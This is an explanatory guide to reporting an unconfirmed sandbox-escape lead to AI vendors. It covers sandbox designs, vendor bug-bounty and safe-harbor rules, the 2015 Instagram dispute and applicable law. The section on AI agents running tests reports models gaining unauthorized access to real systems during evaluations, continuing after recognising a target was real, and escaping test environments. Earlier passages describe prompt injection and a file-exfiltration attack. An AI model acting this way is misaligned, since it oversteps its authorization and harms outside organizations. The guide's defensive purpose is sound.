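# Reporting an Unconfirmed Sandbox Escape to an AI Vendor

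## What is an unconfirmed sandbox-escape lead?

Many AI products can write and run programs for the user. They run them in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code can reach. The isolation boundary separates the sandbox from whatever the code must not reach (the host machine, other customers, the vendor's internal networks), and code that crosses it has escaped. Security researchers look for escapes and report them to the vendor. Sometimes they have only a lead, an observation that suggests a vulnerability but does not establish one.

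Suppose a researcher asks a hosted AI assistant to run a short script that lists the folders it can see. Most are ordinary system folders, but one has a name that looks like another company's project and a date two days before the session began. The researcher has not opened it. The folder may hold another customer's data. It may equally hold sample material that the vendor copies into every sandbox, or something the vendor's staff left behind after a test. It is even possible that no script ran and the model made up the list. OpenAI warns researchers in the rules of its bug bounty (a program that pays for reports of flaws) that a model can simulate a computer executing code, and it refuses reports of such simulated execution.

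### Why AI products run code in sandboxes

The code can be dangerous even when the user means no harm. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) lists what AI agents run on developers' machines: shell commands generated by a language model, third-party scripts the agent fetched, and plugins of unknown origin. An attacker can also hide instructions in a file or web page that the model reads, which is called prompt injection.

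Defences other than a sandbox leave gaps. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved roughly 93% of the permission prompts from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, so approval was close to a formality. On a prompt-injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The company has also seen its models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to finish a task. A sandbox limits the damage whether the user, an attacker or the model is at fault, as long as the code inside can't get out.

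How well a sandbox contains a program depends a good deal on the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls files, memory and network connections. Programs use system calls to request access to these, and sandboxes differ in which kernel handles the calls.

The lightest sandboxes use operating-system restrictions. The program uses the computer's ordinary kernel, which refuses certain requests. OpenAI's developer documentation explains that Codex, its coding agent, works this way on a Mac, using Apple's built-in Seatbelt framework. A container gives a program its own view of files and processes, but the program still uses the host's kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a paper on securing agents in container clusters, notes that a single kernel vulnerability is therefore enough for an escape. Google Cloud states in a heading that traditional Linux containers "are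 not sandboxes".

Stronger designs add a second kernel. gVisor, an open-source tool, intercepts the program's system calls and answers them with its own kernel, written from scratch. The gVisor developers say an attacker would have to break both this kernel and the host's, which share no code. A small virtual machine, or microVM, runs a separate Linux kernel behind a boundary that the processor's hardware enforces. Firecracker, an open-source program from AWS for running microVMs, omits graphics and most legacy devices to stay small. *Tracekit Box* (2026) reports that it boots in the low hundreds of milliseconds, which is fast enough to give every job its own machine.

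A strong sandbox is still not a good reason to dismiss a lead. Anthropic found gVisor and the virtual-machine software dependable in its own products, but a network proxy that the company had written itself failed. The gVisor developers also list failures that their kernel cannot prevent, such as a flaw in the surrounding container software that starts a workload without gVisor.

### What counts as an escape

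A sandbox escape means reaching something beyond the sandbox. Running code in the sandbox, having administrator rights inside it, and reading its own files look similar in reports, but they are not escapes.

OpenAI's bounty rules state that running code inside the sandbox is intended behavior. OpenAI placed this statement under a heading in capitals with an instruction to stop and not skim, which suggests that it has received many such reports. According to the rules, a user inside the sandbox will see a Linux kernel version dated 2016 and a user account named "sandbox". A researcher who believes that code ran outside the sandbox must include the system's description of itself in the report, so that staff can compare it with these details. Willison remarked in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* (2024) that this passage was more useful than OpenAI's official documentation of the feature.

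Gaining root (the Linux administrator account) inside a sandbox is usually less serious than it seems, because it gives control of the sandbox rather than the whole machine, as it would on an ordinary server. It can still matter, because some layers of protection may depend on the kernel inside the sandbox. For example, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, runs code in a virtual machine with six main isolation mechanisms. Anthropic says that two of them sit outside the virtual machine's kernel and would keep working even if an agent had root, while that kernel enforces the other four. Root there could weaken the defences but would not give access to the host.

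A program can also read the sandbox's own file system, process list and configuration, often including the vendor's scripts, without crossing the sandbox's boundary. Some of what it finds may not be real. Under gVisor, the process list covers only the sandbox's own processes, and a request for the kernel's log returns joke messages that gVisor generates on the spot. Host files can also be visible by design. Cowork mounts the folder that the user selected, and gVisor's quick test mode gives a program read access to the host's whole file system.

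A sandbox boundary can leak without a kernel failure. Suppose a vendor reuses a sandbox for a second customer without clearing it, and that customer reads a file left by the first. The file is inside the second customer's own sandbox, but the boundary has still leaked because the sandbox must not give one customer access to another's data. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a fresh sandbox for each session because one that persists across users becomes a channel between them.

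Data can also leave a sandbox without an escape. An outside party showed Anthropic that a malicious file could make Claude Cowork upload a user's files to an attacker's account through Anthropic's own API, which the product has to allow. "The sandbox worked perfectly", the company wrote, "and yet the data was exfiltrated." Anthropic fixed the vulnerability, but a report that called it a sandbox escape would have pointed the engineers at the wrong component.

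### Hosted and local sandboxes

A hosted sandbox runs on the vendor's servers and a local one runs on the user's own computer, so whom a test can harm depends on the type of sandbox.

The chat product claude.ai runs code in gVisor containers on Anthropic's servers, where the company says its task is to protect its own infrastructure and to protect customers from one another. A researcher who escapes a container reaches other customers' data or a machine that serves them, and even a careful test can disrupt those customers.

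Codex and Claude Code run on the user's machine. Wiesen, an OpenAI engineer, describes Codex as software on a developer's laptop that manages a conversation between the user and a model in the cloud. Here the sandbox protects the laptop from the agent. A researcher who owns the laptop can put a dummy file outside the sandbox and check whether the agent's code can read it. Nobody else's property is at stake, so the researcher can often confirm or discard a lead about a local sandbox within an afternoon.

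Local products produce false alarms of their own, however. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox does not cover the built-in file tools, and certain helper processes run with the user's full access by design. A file from elsewhere on the disk may appear in the output through one of these routes. There may also be no sandbox at all. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper that presents a sandbox for coding agents on the Mac, reports that most users of such agents do not run one. And a local product rarely runs entirely on the user's machine. The model and the vendor's interfaces are on shared servers, so a researcher who follows a lead from the laptop into those systems is testing a hosted service again.

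### A lead and a confirmed vulnerability

*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines vulnerabilities as "conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". To show that a sandbox escape meets this definition, a researcher must show that the code reached something outside the boundary and that the vendor did not intend the sandbox to reach it. In the case of the strange folder, the researcher knows neither. The folder's name and date are evidence, but the vendor may have a simple explanation for both.

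*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, defines a vulnerability more loosely, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. It defines an incident as a real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. A researcher could argue that a strong lead already meets this definition of a vulnerability. The stricter usage is safer in a report, because a reader at the vendor will take "vulnerability" to mean that somebody has confirmed the flaw.

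An unconfirmed lead is still appropriate to report. ISO/IEC 30111, *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability handling processes* (2019), is the international standard for how vendors handle vulnerabilities, and it covers "potential vulnerabilities" from its first line. Its process includes verification as a phase after the vendor receives a report, and doesn't require proof before then.

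### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and agreeing with them when to make it public. Two companion standards cover the process. ISO/IEC 29147 covers the exchange between vendors and the people who report flaws to them, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how vendors investigate and fix those flaws. Both are under revision. A working draft, *Cybersecurity — Vulnerability handling and disclosure processes*, will replace the 2019 text of 30111, and the Institute for Standardization of Serbia lists a new project for 29147, registered in October 2025.

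More recent, and free to read, is CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote it with the US National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity bodies of Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Taken together with CERT/CC's guide, it gives this sequence:

1. The researcher sends a report to the vendor, or to a coordinator, a third party that mediates between the two.
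2. The vendor acknowledges it. CISA and its partners suggest a deadline such as two to three business days, and a channel separate from customer support, where staff may overlook the report or leak it.
3. The vendor verifies the report and decides how urgent it is. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* includes a table of who does what, and for validation the finder's and reporter's cells are empty. The work belongs to the vendor and, where there is one, the coordinator.
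4. The vendor develops a fix, and the reporter may confirm that it works. With a hosted product the vendor usually installs the fix as well, and customers need do nothing.
5. The parties publish. Each of them may issue an advisory, and CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* sets the goal that they all do so at the same time.

The third step includes triage, the vendor's first assessment of whether a report is valid, how serious it is and who should handle it. Staff often score the seriousness using CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. They also look for a proof of concept, the steps or code that let someone else reproduce what the researcher saw. CISA and its partners count a proof of concept as part of an ideal report, but their example of the minimum is "a summary of the vulnerability or proof of concept", so a vendor that follows them can accept a summary alone.

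At the fifth step, the flaw often gets a CVE, a public identifier for a known vulnerability. Under the same guidance, vendors publish the CVE record after confirming and mitigating the flaw, so an unconfirmed lead has no CVE.

A vulnerability disclosure policy sets out how researchers should report, what they may test and what they can expect in return, but it need not offer payment. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* requires US federal agencies to publish such a policy, but not to run a bug bounty. If a vendor has both, it may be willing to fix problems that the bounty doesn't cover.

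A case from 2026 shows how a report's eligibility for a bounty can be confused with the need for a fix. On February 24 the Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes researchers' findings to vendors, reported poor isolation in a product's JavaScript sandbox. The vendor acknowledged the report the next day, asked for clarification on March 5 and received it on March 9. On April 6, 41 days after the report, the vendor said it had reproduced the behaviour. A week later it rejected the report as out of scope for its bug bounty. The Zero Day Initiative replied that it accepted no bounties and asked for the date of the fix.

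### The fact that the researcher may not check

In that case the reporter could describe the flaw well enough for the vendor to reproduce it. The researcher with the strange folder is in a harder position. Opening the folder would probably show whether it holds sample files, which would make the lead worthless, or another customer's work, which would mean the vendor has a serious breach. But OpenAI, for one, forbids researchers to access other people's data, and the researcher can't know whose data this is without looking.

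The vendor's engineers can check the folder, and they can read the records of what created it without asking anyone's permission. But they need a reason to spend the time, and a report that says only "possible escape, unverified" gives them a poor one. CERT/CC observes that some reports describe a problem in so little detail that the vendor finds it difficult or impossible to reproduce. The researcher, who doesn't know what is in the folder, therefore has to persuade the vendor to check it.

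## How far may a researcher test before stopping to report?

The researcher could probably find out what the strange folder contains by running one more command, but whether they may do so depends on the vendor's testing rules and ultimately on criminal law. Vendors agree that researchers must not look through other people's data. They are less clear about whether researchers may try to break out of a sandbox at all, and about how much a researcher who stops early has to prove.

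### The testing rules of four vendors

Anthropic last revised its bug bounty policy on May 7, 2026. Microsoft applies the same rules of engagement to all its online services, including AI, and the table shows them as of July 2026. The version of OpenAI's rules used here is from November 2025. Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, used here in their March 2025 version, cover only its cloud products. OpenAI and Google may have changed their rules since.

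| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May the researcher try to break isolation? | No specific clause. Researchers may exploit a flaw only as far as they must to prove that a potential vulnerability exists. | No specific clause. Running code inside the sandbox is out of scope. | Yes, for shared service containers and "AI system boundaries". | No specific clause, but running code outside a sandbox is in the highest reward class. |
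| When must testing stop? | At the minimum proof. | When a flaw exposes data that belongs to others or is confidential to OpenAI. | Immediately on success. | Researchers should report as soon as they discover a potential issue. |
| What about data seen by accident? | Report the access and keep no data. | Stop, report immediately and delete all copies. | Stop, notify Microsoft, delete the data, mention it in the report and share it with nobody. | No specific clause. Researchers must never try to access anyone else's data. |
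| Whose accounts may the researcher use? | No attacks on other people's accounts. | The researcher's own, unless OpenAI authorizes others. | The researcher's own, or assets with explicit authorization. | The researcher's own. |

Vendors can change their terms at any time, so a researcher should read the current version on the day of the test and save a copy. Anthropic applies the policy that was in effect when the researcher disclosed the flaw.

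Microsoft is the most permissive about attempts and encourages researchers to try to break out of shared containers, such as those in which its Azure Functions service runs customers' code. Its rules after a successful escape are the strictest, and ban every further step, such as listing internal files, collecting secrets or running additional code. A researcher therefore can't run a second command to check where the first one ran. They should decide beforehand what single harmless output from the attempt would show that the code was outside the container.

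Microsoft also requires researchers to stay within their own tenant (a customer's separate section of the cloud) or other assets they have permission to test. But an escape from a shared container ends on a machine that belongs to Microsoft, so every successful attempt leaves the tenant. This requirement is compatible with the clause about containers only if the researcher starts in their own tenant and stops as soon as the attempt gets out. The only example Microsoft gives for "AI system boundaries" is bypassing the restrictions in a system prompt (a vendor's standing instructions to a model), which has little to do with isolating code. A researcher with a lead about an AI product's code sandbox therefore has a stronger basis for testing under the clause about containers, and should ask Microsoft if the product doesn't clearly fall under it.

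OpenAI requires a system description with a claimed escape, and a researcher must run a command outside the sandbox to get it. Microsoft might treat that command as forbidden additional code, so a researcher who switches between vendors' products can't assume the same testing is allowed.

Google set the oldest and simplest limit in 2010, when it told researchers demonstrating a flaw to target only their own account or a test account. This works well for ordinary web flaws, because a researcher can open two accounts and try to read one account's data from the other. It helps less with a shared sandbox, where the researcher can't choose whose data an escape might expose.

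The duty to delete data conflicts with the wish to keep evidence, but a researcher can delete the data and still record where and when it appeared, and in which session, so that the vendor can look it up. With a hosted assistant, a copy may also remain in the conversation history on the vendor's servers. Deleting the conversation could destroy a record the vendor needs, so the researcher should identify the conversation in the report and ask at once what to do with it.

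The exception for accidents is narrow. Anthropic excuses access to stored data if it is "inadvertent", and a researcher who reruns a script to see the same stranger's file again can hardly claim that the second look was an accident. Microsoft includes metadata and names in its examples of data that researchers may not extract, so if the strange folder's name identifies a customer, even listing it again for a cleaner screenshot could break Microsoft's rules.

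### The demand for a proof of concept

Anthropic tells researchers to stop early, but it also tells them to validate every vulnerability and provide "a working proof of concept". It may close false or theoretical reports generated by automated scanners or AI. This is understandable because a language model can in seconds produce a plausible report about a flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer may need hours to refute it. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* similarly warn that the company may suspend people who send many reports that no human has validated.

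When a product is hosted, the demand for proof can conflict with the limits on testing, because fully proving that the sandbox leaks may require reading the leaked data, which Anthropic tells researchers to avoid. This conflict doesn't arise with a local product, because the researcher can complete the escape on their own laptop.

Anthropic's policy describes permitted research as a search for "a potential vulnerability or any associated indicator of a vulnerability", and an indicator is much the same as a lead. Anthropic also promises to evaluate reports of potential vulnerabilities and to do the validation itself where it decides that a vulnerability exists. The policy can therefore be read as requiring the researcher to show that the indicator is real and leaving Anthropic to find out whether it amounts to an escape. But the person doing triage could just as easily read it more strictly.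 If researchers must validate all vulnerabilities, a report whose sender admits that the vulnerability is unconfirmed does not meet the requirement.

Google's rules have the same problem. Google judges a report by its "actual reported impact", not by what the flaw might do, and expects a valid attack scenario before it pays. Yet when researchers ask how to demonstrate severity without snooping around, Google tells them to submit the report as soon as they find a potential issue. It adds that its panel considers the maximum impact, and that it routinely pays more for good reports from researchers who couldn't fully analyze the impact.

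Microsoft wants researchers to report a vulnerability as soon as they find it, and it accepts a working exploit afterwards. This helps researchers who need more time, but not those who can never write the exploit because it would have to access someone else's data.

### Proving the observation instead of the escape

A researcher can often satisfy both demands by proving less. The researcher has seen a folder but has not confirmed a breach, so the proof of concept only has to reproduce the folder. The report can include the script, the product settings and the time, and claim only that the script lists a folder that the account's owner did not create. An engineer at the vendor can then run the script and, unlike the researcher, has the authority to open the folder.

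Researchers already report ordinary web flaws without testing how far they reach. In *How I gained access to Chef, Docker, AWS, and MongoDB instances*, Curry describes reporting a flaw that let him make a company's server send requests on his behalf. He told the company that the flaw could probably reach several internal domains, but that he hadn't tried because the attempt might look malicious. The company triaged the report the same day and fixed the flaw four days later. But Curry had already confirmed a vulnerability, and only its reach was untested. The researcher with the folder can't yet say whether there is a vulnerability, so a vendor has less reason to react as quickly.

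The approach fails when the observation doesn't repeat. If an earlier customer left the folder behind, the engineer's new session may start in a clean sandbox and show nothing. Repetition can even be evidence against a breach, because a folder that appears in every session is probably sample material that the vendor copies into each sandbox, while a real leftover might appear only once. Other leads can be both reproducible and serious. For example, a sandbox that reached a forbidden network address every time would be both.

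A vendor may also have too narrow an idea of an escape. OpenAI's check of the system description makes sense for claims that code ran on another machine. But a file left by an earlier customer would be inside a normal sandbox, so the description would look normal. Somebody who applied the check mechanically would close the report as ordinary sandboxed execution. The researcher can reduce this risk by stating at the top of the report that the concern is another customer's data inside the sandbox and that no code appears to have run outside it.

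If the vendor insists on more proof, the researcher can ask for permission to take a specific next step. Anthropic has an address for questions about whether planned research fits its policy. Google tells researchers to talk to it first if they are unsure whether it can authorize a test, and Microsoft tells them to stop and contact it if they are unsure whether an action is safe. Asking may take a few days, but it leaves a written record of what the researcher asked and when.

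### The Instagram dispute of 2015

A dispute between Facebook and the researcher Wes Wineberg shows what can go wrong when a researcher keeps testing after proving a flaw. In late 2015 Wineberg, a contract employee of the security company Synack, was testing Facebook-owned Instagram in his own time. Threatpost, a security news site, reported both sides' accounts of the dispute.

Another researcher had told Wineberg about a publicly reachable Instagram server, and Wineberg found that he could run his own code on it. He then copied a database of 60 employee accounts from the server and cracked 12 of the passwords. He reported the flaw on October 21 and his access to the accounts a day later. Facebook put the server behind a firewall. On October 28, Facebook told him that his second report, about weak accounts, was outside the bounty's scope, and on November 16 it paid him $2,500 for the first.

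Wineberg had also looked at a configuration file on the server and found a pair of access keys for Amazon's cloud storage. The keys let him list 82 storage containers but open only one. In that one he found a second pair of keys, which opened all 82. He downloaded several of the containers, which held source code, the keys used to sign Instagram's apps, and much else. He wrote that he could have used this material to impersonate Instagram or any of its users.

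Wineberg submitted the last of his three reports by December 1. That day, Alex Stamos, Facebook's chief security officer, called Synack's chief executive, Jay Kaplan. According to Wineberg, Stamos raised the possibility of legal action and involving law enforcement, and wanted the findings kept private. Stamos denied threatening legal action or asking Synack to fire Wineberg. He said he had told Kaplan he wanted to keep the matter "out of the hands of the lawyers on both sides", and that he couldn't allow a precedent for taking "unnecessary amounts of data" in the name of research.

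The two sides also disagreed about why Facebook had called Wineberg's employer, Synack. Engadget's *Facebook accuses bug hunter of unethical behavior* (2015) quotes Stamos's explanation that Wineberg had written to Facebook from a Synack address and that Synack used his blog posts for marketing. SecurityWeek reported that Synack later clarified that he had done the work in his free time. Facebook also denied forbidding him to publish and said it had only asked him not to reveal the non-public information he had taken.

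Although Facebook's e-mails to Wineberg mentioned user privacy, its main complaint, made in a public statement, was that he had pulled "private, non-user data" and withheld bugs. Engadget also carried Facebook's statement that it had no evidence of anyone accessing user data. A researcher can therefore get into serious trouble without touching customer files, because the vendor's own secrets are off limits too.

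Wineberg had a fair argument. Facebook would not have learned from the first report alone that one server's configuration file led to its signing keys. He also doubted that Facebook had fixed the underlying weaknesses, which included a lack of monitoring. Without monitoring, Facebook might never learn whether someone else had taken the same route. Facebook had also given researchers a reason to look for serious bugs. According to Sophos, it had earlier promised that if there was a million-dollar bug, it would pay for it.

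Even so, Wineberg didn't need to download the containers to make this argument. He had proven on October 21 that he could run code on the server. When he found the first pair of keys, he could have reported them and let Facebook work out what they opened. Facebook would have learned of the same weakness sooner. Clearer rules might also have shortened the dispute. According to Threatpost, Facebook told Wineberg that it "discourages" researchers from acting on the flaws they find, which is weaker than a ban. Microsoft now prohibits researchers from using credentials that aren't theirs, wherever they found them, and from moving to other systems after a successful exploit. Those two rules cover almost everything Wineberg did with the keys.

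A researcher who finds a key in an AI product's sandbox should note where it is, leave it unused and report it, as Wineberg could have done.

### What safe harbor promises

Stamos and Wineberg disagreed about whether Facebook had threatened legal action. Safe harbor, a vendor's promise not to take legal action over research that follows its rules, is meant to prevent such disputes.

The promise matters because anti-hacking law depends on authorization. *DOJ releases updated charging policy* (The Federal Docket, 2022) explains that in *Van Buren v. United States* the Supreme Court narrowed the main US federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), to people who access data without any authorization. It no longer covers people for misusing data they are entitled to access. A customer of an AI product has permission to run code in the sandbox but generally has none to enter the host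 machine. The customer's legal permission therefore ends roughly at the isolation boundary, unless the vendor extends that permission.

HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs for other companies, recommends in its *Safe Harbor FAQ* that each vendor state explicitly that it considers good-faith research authorized and will not take legal action over it. The FAQ adds that such a statement may help to distinguish a researcher's test from a data breach under many privacy laws, which are unclear about what counts as a reportable breach. The vendor's lawyers therefore have their own reasons to care how much a researcher saw.

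The four vendors differ in the legal protection they offer researchers. Microsoft's is the most detailed. Microsoft promises not to pursue civil or criminal action, or notify law enforcement, over accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty terms. It treats research that follows the terms as "authorized" under the CFAA, and it waives claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts the bypassing of technical protections. (Microsoft dates these terms November 20, 2026, but they were already online in early October, so the date may be a mistake.) Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action against researchers who make a good-faith effort to follow its policy, but it does not declare their research authorized. OpenAI declares that researchers are authorized to test in compliance with its policy, and it offers safe harbor on that condition. Google's cloud rules of March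 2025 contain no safe harbor, only a reminder that testing must not violate any law.

All of these promises have conditions. Anthropic and OpenAI both require researchers to report unconditionally, without threats or extortion. Anthropic decides "in our sole determination" whether someone acted in good faith, and Microsoft reserves the sole right to decide whether a violation was accidental or in good faith. Safe harbor is therefore least certain for researchers who may have gone too far, and they need it most. Contacting Microsoft before acting improves a researcher's odds, because Microsoft treats prior contact as a significant factor in its decision.

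HackerOne also offers a ready-made text that vendors can adopt, the Gold Standard Safe Harbor. Anthropic's policy record on HackerOne (Anthropic, 2026) lists the company's older disclosure program, now closed to new reports, as covered by this text. The same field is blank in the record for the current bounty. That could mean that the text no longer applies or that nobody filled in the field, so a researcher who wants to rely on the text should ask Anthropic first.

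On January 20, HackerOne (2026) announced a separate text for AI, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, saying that legal ambiguity slows responsible testing of AI systems. Ilona Cohen, the company's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that it builds on the Gold Standard text and extends to fields such as AI safety, where researchers study unintended behaviour. This could help a researcher whose lead began with a model doing something odd rather than with a conventional software flaw, but the safe harbor binds only the organizations that adopt it.

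### Other companies and prosecutors

A vendor can give permission only for what it controls. Microsoft warns that it cannot bind third parties, who may still sue or go to the police. Google says it can't authorize tests of systems that its suppliers and partners operate, and its cloud rules don't authorize tests of customers' applications.

With an AI product, the third party might be the customer whose project is in the strange folder, the cloud company that owns the server, or the operator of a tool connected to the model. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) links models to outside tools and data. OpenAI (2026) requires researchers who test MCP risks under its Safety Bug Bounty, a separate program for AI abuse and safety risks, to comply with the terms of any third party involved. A researcher inside a sandbox usually can't tell who owns what is outside it, which is a good reason to stop at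 the boundary even when the vendor would forgive a step across it.

Before Microsoft passes the substance of a report to an affected third party, it obtains that party's written commitment not to take legal action against the researcher. It reveals the researcher's identity only with the researcher's written permission. If a third party sues a researcher who has followed the rules, Microsoft will make it known that the researcher complied. But a court could order Microsoft to share information over its objections.

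Prosecutors can bring charges without a vendor's consent. In the United States, the Department of Justice limited this risk in May 2022 with a policy that, for the first time, directed prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw. The word "solely" excludes someone who finds vulnerabilities in order to extort the devices' owners and calls it research, an example Legal News (2022) takes from the policy.

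The policy does have some force inside the department. Marañon (2022) explains in *Department of Justice Revises Policy for Charging Cases* that all federal prosecutors must follow the policy and consult the department's computer-crime section. According to Legal News, if that section recommends against a charge, prosecutors must inform the Deputy Attorney General before going ahead and in some cases need approval.

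But the policy covers only how prosecutors use the statute, which is unchanged. The department can revise the policy, as it did when it replaced the 2014 version. It doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called it a "good start" that did not "go far enough", according to The Federal Docket. The department now keeps the announcement in an archive with a warning that it may be outdated, so a researcher should check the current policy before relying on it.

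The US policy gives no protection from prosecutors in Europe. In the United Kingdom, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a computer while knowing the access is unauthorized. In the European Union, a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalize intentional access without right, at least when the person got past a security measure and the case is not minor. Each member state has its own law and prosecutors, so the same test may carry different risks in different states. Both UK and EU law take into account permission from whoever controls the system, so a vendor's written authorization is valuable for testing the vendor's own machines, but it doesn't cover anyone else's. Protection for researchers depends on national law, which can change, so a researcher in Europe should check the current law in their own country before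 relying on a US company's promise.

### When an AI agent runs the tests

A researcher may want to use an AI agent for the testing because it can try many variations of a script. The vendor's rules still apply. Microsoft addresses its rules to "any individual or entity conducting security testing", so a researcher can't expect to avoid responsibility by blaming the agent. If the researcher has to stop once a test succeeds, so does the agent, and an instruction in the prompt is a weak way to ensure that it stops.

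Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what happened when the company relied on a prompt telling Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. In these security exercises, the models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner, the test machines did have internet access. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorized access to real systems, affecting three organizations.

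The prompt in these runs contained a false statement about the environment and didn't limit where the models could look, so the incidents don't show that a model would ignore a clear prohibition. Anthropic thinks a prompt listing the systems in scope would probably have prevented the incidents, so such a prompt is worth writing. The models also ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its public products, which it says would have blocked this behaviour.

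The models' behavior after they saw evidence of the mistake is more worrying for a researcher who needs an agent to stop. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that the system it was attacking was real, and it continued each time. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its next step would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model did stop when it concluded that its target was real, but only after scanning roughly 9,000 targets and compromising one company's application. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison of the models. They do show that an agent can cross a boundary because it mistakes a real system for a simulated one, and can continue after noticing the mistake.

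Testing a suspected sandbox leak is harder still, because the researcher already doubts the barrier that would normally contain the agent. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. The researcher therefore needs limits that would still work if the sandbox failed.

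Most of these limits are simple. The agent can run on a separate machine that holds none of the researcher's passwords or keys, behind a firewall that allows connections only to the product under test. Anthropic concluded that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal its problem sooner. A researcher can do both on a small scale, for example by confirming before the first test that the agent's machine can't open an ordinary website. The decision to stop should also rest with a person who reads each result, or with a program that ends the session at the first unexpected output, rather than with the model.

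The researcher should also keep a full log and shouldn't count on anyone else to notice a mistake. Anthropic didn't find its earliest incidents, which dated from April, until late July, and neither of the two organizations it had reached by the time it wrote its account had detected the activity. If the agent goes too far, the researcher can use the log to tell the vendor exactly what the agent touched.

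With a hosted product, however, the researcher's firewall protects only the researcher's own systems. A script the agent sends to the vendor's sandbox runs on the vendor's machine and can reach whatever the sandbox fails to block. A person should therefore read and approve each script before the agent sends it, although this loses much of the speed that made the agent attractive. The agent can work more freely when the sandbox runs locally, on a spare computer with dummy files and no access to anyone else's systems.

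## What can be established without crossing the boundary?

A researcher can learn a good deal from inside a sandbox without breaking the vendor's rules. Suppose a hosted code tool lists a directory whose file names match nothing the session created. The researcher sees the directory in three sessions, on two of their own accounts, and opens none of the files. The directory may be part of the standard image, the set of files from which the vendor starts every sandbox, or it may belong to other customers.

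This lead is stronger than the strange folder, which the researcher saw only once. It also carries less risk, because the file names don't identify anyone. If a file name had looked like the name of a company's project, as the folder's did, the researcher might not have been allowed to look again under some vendors' stopping rules.

### Six levels of evidence

The table runs from the weakest evidence of a leak to the strongest.

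| Evidence | What it adds | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher sees something odd once. | A reason to look again | Almost everything, including whether any code ran |
| It happens again in the same session. | A passing error becomes less likely. | The session may have created the files, or the model may be repeating its own invention. |
| It happens in fresh sessions and on a second account the researcher owns. | The cause probably lies in the product. | Whether the vendor intended it |
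| The researcher excludes the ordinary explanations. | A leak becomes a serious possibility. | Any explanation that only the vendor can check |
| The researcher reproduces the mechanism on their own equipment. | A way in which the leak could happen | Whether the vendor's version and settings allow it |
| The vendor confirms the crossing. | The boundary failed in the real product. | Often the cause, and how far the flaw reaches |

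A researcher needn't go through the levels in order. Someone who starts by reading a sandbox's source code may reproduce a flaw on their own machine before seeing any sign of it in a product. A file that an earlier customer left behind may appear only once, so a real leak can stay at the first level until the vendor investigates. A vendor may also reproduce the behaviour and still reject the report, as happened in the JavaScript case that the Zero Day Initiative reported.

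In the example, the three sessions make a random glitch unlikely, and the second account makes it unlikely that the researcher created the files and forgot about them. Neither shows whose files they are. A directory in the standard image would appear in every sandbox, but so would a storage area the vendor had mistakenly connected to every customer's sandbox. The two accounts are also less independent than they seem, because if the researcher used both from the same place on the same day, the vendor may have run all three sessions on one faulty machine. Spreading the sessions over several days makes this less likely.

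Changes in the listing would help tell the two explanations apart. Files in a standard image stay the same until the vendor updates it, while customers would add and remove files all day. The researcher can compare the three listings they already have. But listing the files every hour would mean monitoring what may be other people's work, and the vendor can find out much faster who writes to the directory.

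### Ordinary explanations

The researcher should look for ordinary explanations first, because a plausible report can easily be wrong. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives an example from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic offers its AI models to researchers who look for software flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports through the project and analysed 34. He found that six were real but of low severity and that 19 weren't vulnerabilities, though he still had to work through those 19. The reports concerned one open-source program, so the proportion may be quite different for odd directories in a sandbox.

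The researcher should first check whether the model invented the listing. The script that lists the directory can also calculate a checksum (a short code computed from data) of a long random string, which the researcher can compare with the same checksum calculated on their own computer. A model that only pretended to run the script would almost certainly get the checksum wrong. The model could also run the script correctly but misreport the result in its reply, so the researcher should read the tool's raw output or have the script calculate a checksum of the listing as well.

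Asking the model is a poor substitute for this check. *Jailbreaking GPT-4's code interpreter*, a LessWrong post about an early version of OpenAI's tool, reports that the model's statements about its sandbox were wrong.

The files may also have come with the standard image. *Prompt Injecting Your Way to Shell* (Figueroa, 2024) describes listing internal directories in ChatGPT's Debian Linux container and uploading, running and moving files there. Figueroa wrote that this "feels like full access within a sandboxed shell", but he never left the sandbox. A researcher can use the sandbox's package manager (the program that installs software) to check whether a package owns the directory, and can compare the directory's date with those of the system folders around it. If a package owns it, the directory is probably not evidence of an escape. If none does, the researcher has learned little, because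 the vendor may have copied the files in without using the package manager. Only the vendor can check the directory against the instructions used to build the image.

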